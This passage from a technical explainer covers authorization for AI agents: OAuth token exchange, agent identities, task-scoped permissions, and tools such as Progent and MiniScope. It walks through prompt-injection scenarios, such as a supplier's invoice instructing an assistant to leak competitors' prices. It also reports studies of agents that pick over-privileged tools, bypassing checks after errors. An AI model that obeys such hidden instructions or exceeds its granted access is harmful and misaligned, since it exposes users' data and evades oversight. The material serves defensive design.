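| Draft purchasing mail | No | Yes | No |

When the assistant works for Dana, it can read only invoices. It can't read the payroll because the agent doesn't have permission, and it can't read contracts because Dana doesn't. The rule also fixes the problem with the shared assistant, since Tomas can see only the delivery schedule through it, however many permissions it needs for Ruth and the company's lawyer.

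Intersecting the user's permissions with the agent's is too strict for some jobs. An agent that tells Tomas how much holiday he has left might need to read a personnel system that he can't open, so the rule would block it. The company could give Tomas permission to read his own leave record, which is probably what it meant to allow. Otherwise, the company has to exempt the agent from the rule and check its code as carefully as Hardy's compiler needed to be checked. The rule also doesn't work for the overnight invoice checker, because no user is signed in, so there are no user permissions to intersect with its own.

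The two sets of permissions must also describe the same things. Dana might be allowed to read only northern suppliers' invoices, while the agent has a general "read invoices" scope. The invoice system usually stores Dana's permissions for individual records, and the service that issues tokens stores the scopes the agent may have. To apply both limits, the invoice system needs reliable information about Dana and the agent in the same request.

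### Exchanging two tokens for one

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, the standard that defines impersonation and delegation, provides a way to get such a token. Developers often call it RFC 8693. The exchange takes place at an authorization server, which issues tokens for the company's systems. When Dana asks what the company owes Harlow Supplies, it could go like this:

1. Dana signs in, and the assistant's software receives a token that represents her. This is the subject token.
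2. The software also obtains a token that represents the agent, the actor token.
3. It sends both to the authorization server, names the invoice system as the destination and asks for the scope "invoices.read".
4. The server checks that both tokens are valid and applies the company's policy. Dana's token can include a claim called "may_act", which identifies a party that may act for her, and the server can compare the agent with it.
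5. The server returns a new token, and the software attaches it to the request for Harlow's invoices.

The new token could contain these claims, which are the individual statements inside a token:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "invoice-system",
  "exp": 1796119200,
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "office-assistant" }
}
```

The subject claim, "sub", identifies Dana, and the actor claim, "act", identifies the assistant. The token comes from the company's login service, works only at the invoice system and expires at 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026. Issuers typically sign tokens like this, so the assistant can't replace Dana's name or add a scope without invalidating the signature.

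Jones and colleagues specify that an access decision must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Here, the top-level claims include Dana's identity and the scope, and the current actor is the assistant. If other agents handled the job earlier, their names can be nested inside the actor claim as a history, but the invoice system must not use them to decide whether to allow the request.

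A token that names both the user and the agent isn't automatically limited by both parties' permissions. The standard leaves it to the authorization server whether to issue such a token, and it doesn't require the invoice system to compare Dana's permissions with the assistant's. In one workable arrangement, the authorization server grants only scopes that the assistant may have, and the invoice system then checks whether Dana may open each invoice. If each is configured to rely on the other to apply the assistant's limits, the assistant gets all of Dana's access.

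Without an actor token, the exchange has only Dana's token and can produce impersonation but not delegation. In the standard's example of this, the new token has the user's name and no actor claim.

Jones and colleagues also warn that if the authorization server doesn't check which program is asking, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others. Cancelling Dana's original token doesn't necessarily cancel the token the assistant got from it, which is a good reason to keep token lifetimes short. The tokens in the standard's examples last between a minute and an hour.

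### Entra's on-behalf-of flow

Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes how an agent acts for a signed-in user in Entra. The agent's software first uses the blueprint's credential to get an intermediate token, as in the overnight invoice checker's sign-in. But this time Dana has also signed in to an application, which passes her token to the agent's software. Acting as the agent identity, the software sends both tokens to Entra and requests a scope at a particular service. Entra validates both tokens and returns a new one for that service.

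Entra makes two checks to stop the software from combining mismatched tokens. Dana's token must have been issued for this blueprint, so Entra rejects one issued for Microsoft Graph. The intermediate token must come from the same blueprint and match the agent identity making the request. Neither check ties Dana's token to one agent, so the software could presumably use it with any agent identity under the blueprint.

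The request uses a different OAuth format from RFC 8693, though its purpose is much the same. Entra's token may therefore not contain the actor claim shown above, so developers should check how the receiving service identifies the agent.

When Dana connected ChatGPT to SharePoint as an ordinary application, she saw a consent page listing the permissions it requested. An Entra agent identity can't open an interactive sign-in page, and trying to get Dana's consent for it returns an error. Instead, an administrator preauthorizes the agent by consenting to the delegated permissions on the blueprint and making them inheritable. Every agent identity created from the blueprint then receives those permissions without further consent. The inheritance works only within one organisation's directory.

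This saves employees from approving the same permissions for each new agent, and an administrator may judge those permissions better than Dana would. But in Microsoft's general account of delegation, the user controls which rights pass to the agent, whereas here an administrator chooses them for everyone and Dana may never see the list.

Dana's own permissions still limit each request, so the result is a form of permission intersection. However, the agent's permissions are only as precise as the token's scopes. With a scope as broad as "read files", the agent can read the old payroll folder for as long as Dana can. The result in the table above depends on having separate permissions for invoices and payroll.

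Microsoft also supports refresh tokens for background work, so the agent can get new access tokens for Dana after she closes the application. This is useful for a long report, but the agent keeps acting for her when she isn't watching.

### Asking for more than a scope can express

Scopes become especially clumsy when an agent uses several services. Jones and colleagues explain that a request listing several scopes and several services covers every scope at every service. If the assistant wants "read" for invoices and "write" for mail, and puts both in one request, it also asks to write invoices and read mail. Separate requests or more specific scope names avoid this, but neither lets the assistant ask for access to only one supplier's unpaid invoices.

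*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, known as RFC 9396, adds a structured alternative. The software sends a list of objects called authorization details, each with a type that determines which other fields it can have. For Dana's question, it could send this:

```
{
  "type": "invoice_access",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "datatypes": ["unpaid_invoice"],
  "identifier": "harlow-supplies"
}
```

The agent could use a second object to request permission to draft one kind of mail. The combinations apply only within each object, so permission to write a draft doesn't become permission to write an invoice. The format can also describe a single payment, including the amount and the payee. An agent with that permission could pay only that amount to that payee, which is much safer than giving it a scope called "payments".

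RFC 9396 provides a format for such limits, but the company or its software supplier must define what "invoice_access" means, and the invoice system must enforce it. If that system supports only "invoices.read", the extra detail has no effect. The standard also doesn't determine what access each task needs, so someone has to work that out.

### When an agent passes work to another agent

Suppose the assistant gives part of its job to a payments agent, which may read invoices and approve payments. Authority should stay the same or shrink at each step, so the rule becomes:

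allowed = user's permissions ∩ first agent's permissions ∩ second agent's permissions

Dana, the assistant and the payments agent share only the permission to read invoices. Dana and the payments agent can also both approve payments. If the payment system checks only their permissions, the assistant can get a payment approved by asking the payments agent, even though it can't approve one itself.

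This can happen in a system that follows RFC 8693 correctly. The payment system must ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request, so it can't refuse one because it came through the assistant. The token's scope therefore has to preserve the assistant's limits. When the payments agent exchanges the assistant's token for its own, the authorization server should refuse to grant any permission that the incoming token lacks. Jones and colleagues say that the new token might be narrower, but they leave the rules for issuing it to each deployment.

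The simplest way to involve another agent is to forward the token unchanged, but this is a mistake. Suppose the assistant uses a small agent to convert Harlow's invoices from euros to pounds, and this converter is only allowed to look up exchange rates. If the assistant forwards its own token, the token's permissions stay the same, but the converter can now read every invoice the token covers. The invoice system also records the converter's actions as the assistant's, because the token names the assistant as the actor.

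With a proper exchange, the authorization server would find no overlap and refuse to issue the converter a token for the invoice system. The assistant could instead send the converter the amounts without a token. Many subtasks need only data that the first agent has already read, so they don't need access of their own.

A similar handover happens without a second agent when an assistant connects to a tool through the Model Context Protocol and the tool's server then has to sign in to a service such as Salesforce. The protocol hadn't fully standardized this second sign-in, which often relied on custom code, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper prepared for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards. Each developer therefore had to decide whether to pass the user's and the agent's identities on to the service.

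An RFC 8693 token can record a chain of actors by nesting one actor claim inside another. The outermost claim identifies the current actor and the innermost identifies the earliest. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard doesn't define common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating this chain across exchanges. They propose six formats. Some disclose the full chain, while others disclose only part of it, which a company might prefer if it doesn't want outsiders to know about its internal agents. The proposal is a draft, not an adopted standard, so services from different vendors can't yet rely on it.

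### Proposals for delegation that others can verify

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (January 2025), South, Marro and colleagues argue that an outside service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has granted the necessary permissions. They propose extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a widely used sign-in standard, with credentials that describe the agent, the user and the permitted actions. They also want to translate permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that people can audit.

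One of their hypothetical examples shows why the receiving service should get more than the user's name. A doctor's agent signs in to a medical portal with basic credentials, and the portal treats it as able to do whatever the doctor can. The agent can't process video, so it ignores a specialist's recording and bases its diagnosis on the text. It adds a standard warning that it didn't use all the available information, but nobody notices. If the credential had described this limitation, the portal could have requested a human review. That would depend on the portal being able to interpret the description and act on it, but the example shows that an agent can be a poor substitute for a user even when its permissions are correct.

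The OpenID Foundation paper also argues for replacing impersonation with delegation. South considers existing OAuth methods adequate when an agent works within one organisation and the user is present. He sees gaps when agents cross organisational boundaries, work unattended or serve several people at once, and says that no popular protocol supports shared agents. The office assistant in the team chat largely fits this description. The paper also warns that users could face thousands of permission requests and start approving them reflexively, while broad approval in advance conflicts with least privilege. Preauthorization in Entra reduces the number of requests, but it does so by granting approval in advance.

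Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that a token's contents stay fixed after the authorization server issues it, while an agent's circumstances keep changing. Their framework instead stores people, agents, resources and delegations as a network of relationships, and searches this network whenever an agent makes a request. An agent may open a resource only if a chain of delegation leads to the agent from a person who may open the resource, and the agent has an active session in an area of work that includes it.

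For example, Dana could delegate to the assistant for one hour, and the software could start the assistant's session in the accounts area. The assistant could then read an invoice that Dana can read in that area. When the hour ends or someone removes the session, the next check fails, and nobody has to revoke a token. A delegation can also require several people's approval or limit how many times agents may pass it on. A limit of zero means the assistant can't delegate to anyone.

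The paper proves that, under stated conditions, an agent gets access only if such a person, chain and session exist. This guards against agents gaining access that no authorized person delegated, but it is weaker than permission intersection for a shared agent. The proof requires that some authorized person delegated to the agent, and the published check takes the agent and the resource as inputs but not the person who asked. If Ruth and Tomas both delegate to the same assistant, and its session covers payroll, Ruth's delegation could satisfy the check when Tomas asks about salaries. A separate agent identity for each user would avoid this.

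Ibrahim and Li also don't prove that authority shrinks along the chain. They leave a formal treatment to future work because what counts as a narrower permission differs between systems. In their main example, a planning agent uses a document reader, which encounters a malicious instruction to push code into production. The reader can't do that because it has permission only to read. But its summary could mislead the planner into delegating the code change to another agent that can make it. The framework would allow this if the user had the right to change the code and the other conditions held.

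Checking the network on every request seems fast enough to be practical. Ibrahim and Li tested synthetic data modelled on Google Drive, with up to 1,000 users and about 786,000 relationships, and on Slack, with up to 1,200 users and about 387,000 relationships. In the largest Drive test, the median time for a check rose from 5.3 milliseconds in the baseline runs to 6.8 in the runs with agents. The mean more than doubled, so some checks were much slower. The runs with agents also included updates to the network, which the baseline runs did not, so the comparison isn't entirely clean. Still, a few milliseconds matter little beside the time a language model takes to answer. The larger difficulty is probably organisational, because every tool has to consult the same system before it acts.

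### Amazon's agent identities and credential broker

Before AWS announced new products in late 2026, its AgentCore service already issued workload access tokens, which bind the user's identity to the agent's. According to AWS's customer guidance, such a token can carry information about the user, so that other services enforce the user's permissions without the agent holding the user's credentials. AWS places this approach at "Proactive", the fourth level of its maturity scale, which suggests that it doesn't expect most customers to start there.

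AWS presented IAM for Agents at its re:Invent conference in December 2026. The name refers to Identity and Access Management, the system AWS uses to control access to its cloud. According to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*, IAM for Agents gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. Previously, several agents might share one IAM role, and a rule written for the role applied to all of them. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* reports that customers can now tell those agents apart and use their identities in access rules. AWS bases each identity on information from the service running the agent rather than on what the agent declares.

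The preview supports agents on AgentCore and on Amazon's service for running software in containers. According to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*, tokens last at most an hour. Certificates, the alternative, last 12 hours by default, and administrators can reduce that to one hour.

This gives a company the agent's half of the intersection. The IAM Credential Broker, which AWS released as a public preview on 29 November 2026, deals mainly with the user's half. It obtains credentials for services outside AWS, such as Salesforce, Snowflake and Microsoft's cloud, through the company's existing sign-in system. According to ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場*, the broker keeps the underlying credentials and, for services that use OAuth, gives the agent only short-lived access tokens. The user approves access once,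 and the broker then renews the tokens in the background.

When an agent acts for a user through the broker, it inherits that user's permissions and no others. Dana's assistant could therefore do everything in Salesforce that she can, unless the OAuth scopes or the company's other rules narrow its access, so ITmedia is too generous in presenting this as a way to maintain least privilege. A single approval with automatic renewal could also outlast the job she gave it for.

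The two products could work together. The broker operates alongside IAM, so a company could presumably use an agent's identity to decide whether it may request a Salesforce token. ITmedia describes Salesforce enforcing and auditing access based on the user's permissions, but it is unclear whether Salesforce also receives the agent's identity and can apply that agent's own limits to a particular record. A company that needs both checks should test this before relying on it, particularly since AWS may change either product before general release.

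A coding assistant on an engineer's laptop runs outside both AgentCore and Amazon's container service, and it usually uses the engineer's credentials. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) demonstrates a partial solution. Popular coding agents put identifying information in environment variables, which are settings that a program passes to the commands it runs. A company's sign-in system can use this information to add claims to a token that record whether an agent is present and which one. A recent AWS feature then copies those claims into AWS's activity log.

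Steele relies on agents generally not hiding their presence. That is reasonable for telling an agent's ordinary activity from the engineer's, but it is a weaker basis for restricting access. A hidden instruction might cause an agent to clear the variables before running a command, and the request could then look like the engineer's own.

### What two names in a token don't prevent

An actor claim has no effect on a service that ignores it. An older invoice system might read the subject claim, which names Dana, and apply only her permissions. If it enforces scopes, a token limited to "invoices.read" still prevents the assistant from approving payments. But if the token has a broad scope such as "finance", and the company relies on the invoice system to look up the assistant's own limits, nothing stops the assistant from approving payments. It is safer to put the assistant's limits in the scope,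 because more services support scopes than actor claims.

Even a service that supports actor claims might not recognise all of them. McGuinness (2026) observes in a draft proposal, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent the actor across different kinds of token. The problem is worse when an assistant controls Dana's browser, because her session cookie contains no actor claim at all. According to South's paper, such agents bypass authorization controls built for requests between programs.

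Data that the agent has already read is harder to control. Suppose Ruth asks the office assistant what the forklift drivers cost in total. She and the assistant are both allowed to read payroll, so the payroll system returns the records, and the assistant saves a summary in its long-term memory. Tomas asks the same question that afternoon. If the assistant answers from memory, it makes no request to the payroll system, which therefore can't check a token or apply the intersection of Tomas's and the assistant's permissions.

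The company could give each user a separate memory, which would protect the summary but stop the assistant from sharing harmless knowledge between colleagues. It could also record the source of each saved item and check the new reader's permission before using it. That works for a copied file but is harder for a summary that combines payroll with five other sources, because the software would have to track all six and withhold the summary if Tomas lacks access to any of them.

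Finally, an attacker can misuse permissions that Dana and the assistant share. Suppose both may read all suppliers' invoices and reply to suppliers by email. Harlow, a supplier, hides an instruction in its invoice for the assistant to reply with competitors' prices. The assistant requests the other invoices with a token that correctly names both Dana and itself, and every check passes because both have permission. The mail system accepts the reply for the same reason. EchoLeak also needed only access that the employee and Copilot shared. Dana asked only about Harlow, so a token limited to Harlow's invoices would have kept the assistant from reading the competitors' prices.

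## Narrowing access to the task in hand

Permission intersection didn't protect the competitors' prices from Harlow's hidden instruction. The overlap between Dana's permissions and her assistant's has to cover every question she might ask, so it includes those prices even though she has asked about only one supplier this morning.

A company can add a third limit for the task itself:

allowed = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

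Suppose Dana asks at 10:00 what the company owes Harlow Supplies, and the task's permissions are to read Harlow's invoices for one hour.

| Request | Dana | The agent | The task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Harlow's invoices at 10:20 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read a competitor's invoices at 10:20 | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Email a supplier at 10:20 | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
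| Read Harlow's invoices at 11:30 | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

Just-in-time access means granting a permission when a task needs it and withdrawing it when the task or a time limit ends. Parkinson and colleagues note that companies can already buy tools that grant people or agents extra access for a limited time, automatically or after someone approves it.

The one-hour limit matters less than the supplier limit, because an assistant can read many invoices in a minute. The time limit mainly protects against a stolen token and hidden instructions the assistant comes across later in the day.

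The structured authorization format described in the last section can express "read Harlow's unpaid invoices". But a person or program has to work out that this is the access Dana's question requires, preferably before the assistant reads anything an attacker could have written.

### Why one narrow token isn't enough

In Parkinson and colleagues' GitHub example, the assistant needed only two of its roughly 40 tools to summarise one repository's open issues, so a token with read access to that repository would be enough. If the user then asks the assistant to fix a failing build, that token won't work because the fix involves changing code. The next task may need a different repository. The user can keep creating new tokens, but many people would eventually create one that covers everything, which would give the assistant access to all 40 or so tools again.

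Issuing a narrow token is easier than knowing what it should allow. An application registered with GitHub (a GitHub App) can already get tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named repositories and permissions. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the agent receives its authority, and that different routes to the same goal can require different permissions. For example, if a build fails because of a library kept in another repository, nobody may know that the assistant needs access to that repository until it reads the error log.

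One response is to start with few permissions and add more as the work requires them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that the Model Context Protocol recommends this approach for scopes. This makes the starting limit less critical, but an attacker can also try to get permissions added, so the system needs a safe way to decide on each addition.

### Progent's rules for individual tool calls

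In Progent, a language model writes the rules for a task and ordinary software enforces them. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a process that would handle Dana's question like this:

1. A language model receives the question and a list of the available tools. It writes a policy, which is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. One rule might allow the invoice search only when the supplier is "Harlow Supplies".
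2. The assistant requests a tool call. Progent compares the call with the rules and blocks it unless a rule allows it. If Progent blocks the call, the assistant receives an error message with the reason and can try something else.
3. After a tool call, a model considers whether the policy might need to change. It doesn't see the tool's result at this point. If it decides that a change might be needed, a model that does see the result proposes a new policy.
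4. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked. If not, Progent applies the new policy automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval from a person or from a rule set in advance.

A new policy counts as a narrowing if it allows only calls that the current policy already allows. The assistant therefore can't gain access between approvals. Harlow's invoice might trick the model into proposing a rule that allows access to competitors' invoices, but the solver would identify this as an expansion. The model that writes the first policy is harder to attack because it hasn't yet read any invoices or emails.

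Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hidden instructions in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which also wrote the policies. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the improvement can't have come from careful approvals. Most of it came from the initial policy, which reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5% even when Progent never updated it. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero.

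Progent has fewer successful attacks to prevent when the agent runs a stronger model. Attacks on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% of the time with it. That is still a useful reduction, but the fall from 39.9% is not a good guide to what a company would gain with a newer model.

Progent could also do harm by refusing calls that a task needs. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks on both benchmarks with Progent as without it, which suggests that wrong refusals rarely ruined a task. This evidence is indirect, because an agent can find another route after an error, so some wrong refusals might only have wasted time. The automatic approvals also helped, since the agent completed fewer tasks when the researchers froze the initial policy.

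*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies, and that hidden instructions in a tool's result could lead the update mechanism to relax those policies. The current version of Progent, revised in May 2026, largely answers the second objection if someone competent handles the approvals. The first still holds, because Progent would also enforce a mistaken initial policy, such as one that lets the assistant search every supplier's invoices.

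Progent also can't stop an attack that needs only the access the task allows. Harlow could hide an instruction telling the assistant to report that a disputed invoice is settled, and the assistant could follow it without making an extra tool call. Shi and colleagues say that attacks on an agent's text output are outside Progent's scope.

The assistant may also be able to get around the check. Companies can run Progent as a separate relay between the agent and its tools, without changing the agent's code, but calls to tools built into the agent then don't pass through it. If one of those tools is a command line and the invoice token is in a file, the assistant could contact the invoice system directly. A token that works only for Harlow's invoices would keep it from reaching any others, so Progent's rules are best used alongside narrow credentials.

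### MiniScope's search for the smallest set of scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the OAuth scopes that services already define. It groups tools by the scopes that permit them and treats a scope that covers more tools as broader. Before starting a task, the agent submits a plan of its tool calls. MiniScope then calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan, prompts the user to approve any they haven't already granted, and checks every call the agent makes afterwards. MiniScope holds the user's credentials, so the model never handles them.

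Suppose Dana asks her assistant to find meeting dates in her email and add them to her calendar. The assistant's plan requires permission to read mail and create calendar events. If the model later tries to delete mail, MiniScope blocks the deletion.

The calculation uses integer linear programming, a standard method for finding the combination of yes-or-no choices that minimizes a given quantity. Here, each choice is whether to grant a permission. Zhu and colleagues compared it with asking a language model to choose the permissions. On synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Notion, proprietary models found the smallest set 70% to 83% of the time, and open-source models 20% to 34%. MiniScope added at most 7% to the time a request took.

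Zhu and colleagues evaluated how small the permissions were, how long the process took and how much effort users had to put in. They didn't set out to measure how many attacks succeeded or how many tasks the agent completed, so their results can't be compared directly with Progent's.

MiniScope can only be as precise as the scopes it works with. If the invoice system offers just "read invoices", MiniScope can't limit the assistant to Harlow's invoices. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't directly prevent an attack that makes the model issue extra calls within an approved scope. Such an attack could therefore still expose the competitors' prices.

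The plan also comes from a model that Zhu and colleagues explicitly do not trust. If an attacker's hidden instruction adds a step to the plan, MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions that includes the added step, and the user has to notice that something is wrong.

Even with an honest plan, there may be no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* examines cases where either of two permissions is sufficient and neither contains the other, and notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solution is unique. For example, the assistant could answer Dana's question with permission to read all of Harlow's records, including its contracts, or with permission to read every supplier's invoices. Which is safer depends on how sensitive the contracts and the other suppliers' invoices are, which can't be determined by counting the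 tools each permission covers.

### Limits on the tool list and limits from the request

According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026), AgenTRIM restricts which tools the agent can see at each step. While answering Dana's question, the assistant might see the invoice search but not the payment-approval tool. This is a sensible precaution, because a model can't pick a tool it can't see.

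But a shorter list doesn't limit how the assistant uses the tools that remain. The invoice search has to be on the list, and it works for any supplier. Shi and colleagues tested a simple filter that removed unneeded tools before the task began, and it let more attacks through than Progent and completed fewer tasks. They attribute this to the filter ignoring the arguments passed to each tool, so it could only block a tool completely or allow every use of it.

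Many developers may not realise that they need the second kind of check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks, the software kits for building agents, and found that they let developers limit the list of tools but don't authorize each call by default. A company that builds Dana's assistant with one of these frameworks would have to add the one-supplier rule itself.

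Under PAuth, a user's request for a task authorizes only the operations the task requires. In their review, Surapani and colleagues raise the problem of ambiguous requests. If Dana writes "settle up with Harlow", she might mean the one overdue invoice or all five open ones. If the software guesses wrong, it will refuse a payment she wanted or permit one she didn't, even when no attacker is involved.

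*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a coding system that sets a limit on permissions for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. Any sub-agents receive their permissions from within that limit. Text in the repository therefore can't influence the limit, but the limit also can't take into account useful information there, such as the name of a broken library in an error log.

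Add-ons can also have excessive permissions. One kind of add-on is an agent "skill", a reusable package of instructions and code for a task such as preparing a certain kind of report. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills and found that 6,590, or just under 10%, included actions beyond what the user's task required. Adding constraints to these skills reduced such actions by about 89%. A company that limits its assistant to Harlow's invoices should apply the same limit to any skill the assistant uses.

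### Whether agents choose the less powerful tool

Task limits would matter less if an assistant could be trusted to use the least-privileged tool that does the job. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, using 544 scenarios and 11 models. In each scenario, the agent had six simulated tools that could all complete the task, but three had more authority than the task required.

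In one scenario, the agent's task is to change an employee's manager. A standard tool makes the change through the personnel system, which checks and logs it. A more powerful tool writes directly to the employee database and skips the checks, and another changes the manager in every company directory at once.

The standard tools also had temporary faults, such as connection errors. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all three standard ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model, did it in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

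GPT-5.2 made an over-privileged choice in 53 scenarios, but it chose the powerful tool first in only five of them. It made 13 of these choices after one standard tool had failed and 35 after two had failed. These results don't show that most agents try the powerful tool first in a third of their tasks. But temporary faults are common in real systems, and an agent that responds to them by bypassing checks could do a lot of damage during an outage.

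Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't necessarily make it less likely to choose more access than a task needs. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B refused far more harmful requests, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at over-privileged choices worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

A company that uses someone else's model usually can't retrain it, but it can change the instructions and tool descriptions. In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested whether such changes help by running the same 544 scenarios on eight models. They labelled each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, told the model to prefer the least privilege, or did both. The table shows how often four of the models completed a task without using a powerful tool.

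| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

For most models, labels alone mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool. In a scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5 without labels tried one standard tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three standard tools and got an error from each before using the same powerful tool. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool, which then worked.

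Claude's scores are low for a different reason. It rarely used a powerful tool, but after three errors it usually stopped and reported the problem, which the researchers counted as an incomplete task. Many companies would prefer that it stop and report the problem than take an unauthorised shortcut.

Given these results, labels and instructions are worth adding, since they take little effort, but they are not a substitute for permissions. Even with both, Qwen3.5 used a powerful tool at some point in 39.3% of scenarios, though nobody was trying to mislead it. If the assistant has no permission to write directly to the employee database, it can't do so even if it tries.

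### Whether users refuse the right requests

Systems that add permissions during a task often ask the user to approve them. Zhu and colleagues describe current products that ask before every tool call, only before high-risk ones, once when the user connects a service, or never. Frequent prompts give users more chances to catch a problem, but they also interrupt the work and tire people out.

Approval fatigue is the tendency to accept requests without reading them after seeing too many. Parkinson and colleagues argue that narrow permissions shift the burden to users, citing one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

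The 93% approval rate doesn't show how carefully users read the prompts. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 requests and hidden instructions cause 10 of them. A user who approves 93% at random will let about nine of the 10 through. A careful user could refuse all 10, along with 60 others that the task didn't need, and still approve 93%. To tell these users apart, the vendor would have to report how often they approved requests they should have refused.

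Relying on approval alone would still be unwise. A user who has approved hundreds of legitimate requests has good reason to expect the next one to be legitimate too, and attackers can exploit that expectation.

Asking users for approval less often should help. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope needed confirmation at rates from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates were expansions that required approval. The two rates are not directly comparable, but both systems ask less often than one that requires approval for every call.

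The wording of the request also matters. Parkinson and colleagues recommend writing it from facts held by the trusted software that issues permissions, not from the agent's explanation, which a hidden instruction may have influenced. Dana might approve "I need more data to finish your summary", but she is more likely to hesitate at "You asked what we owe Harlow Supplies. The assistant is requesting every supplier's invoices."

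### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed "elastic least privilege", a way to let an agent's permissions grow and shrink as it works without asking the user about every change. Their paper does not evaluate the method, and its example comes from a short simulation with numbers chosen to make the behaviour visible.

The example uses a coding assistant whose user owns or contributes to 50 GitHub repositories, 48 of them private.

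| Part | What it means | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Permissions the agent always has | Read the issues in two public repositories |
| Envelope | The most it can get without a change of policy | Read and write code in all 50 repositories, and propose changes |
| Ceiling | Actions and combinations that it may never have | Deletion, administrative changes, and the combination forbidden by the Rule of Two |
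| Lease | How long an extra permission lasts | At most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing |
| Budget | Units that the agent spends while it holds extra permissions | 600 units, refilling at 5 per minute |

The price of an extra permission depends partly on its power. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The price also rises as the session gets closer to the forbidden combination of untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to communicate externally or change something. If φ is the fraction of that combination already present in the session, then:

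cost per minute = (total weight of extra permissions) ÷ (1 − φ)

Suppose the user asks the assistant to fix a failing build in one of the public repositories. Strangers can write issues there, so the session already has untrusted input and φ is 1/3. Reading the code comes to 1 ÷ (2/3), or 1.5 units per minute. Writing to the repository adds the ability to change something, which raises φ to 2/3. Reading and writing together then come to (1 + 3) ÷ (1/3), or 12 units per minute.

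The assistant could request read and write access immediately and hold both for 20 minutes, which would use 240 units. Or it could read for six minutes to find the fault, add write access for six minutes to fix it, and then give up both permissions. Repeated requests use slightly more units, so the second stage would use about 14 units per minute. The total would be (6 × 1.5) + (6 × 14), or 93 units. The staged plan also holds write access for six minutes instead of 20.

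The assistant sees these prices before it chooses, but it has no natural reason to save units, and the labelling experiment gives only modest reason to expect that it will. That experiment tested fixed cost labels without a budget. A budget that can run out might have a stronger effect, but nobody has tested one yet.

The software that issues credentials enforces the other limits even if the model ignores the prices. In the simulated attack, an issue in a public repository contains an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The assistant gets read access to eight private repositories and then cannot afford a ninth. When it tries to propose a public change, the ceiling blocks the request because the session has already combined untrusted input with private data.

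The ceiling therefore prevents the leak, while the budget only limits how much private code the assistant can read. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a disclosure can happen in seconds, so a budget that allows even a few minutes of access may be too large. They recommend putting irreversible actions under the ceiling or requiring approval for each one.

A strict ceiling also gets in the way of legitimate work. A programmer who wants to move code from a private repository to a public one would need an exception from the owner, or a trusted process that cleans the code and passes it to a separate session. An attacker could also stop the user's work, without stealing anything, by making the assistant use up its budget.

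The most demanding assumption is that the agent can act only through the software that issues its permissions. This is false if a token is left in a configuration file or if the assistant works in Dana's signed-in browser. In her browser, its lease on Harlow's invoices could expire at 11:00, but her session would still give it access to everything she can open.

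## Telling agent from user in the records, and withdrawing access

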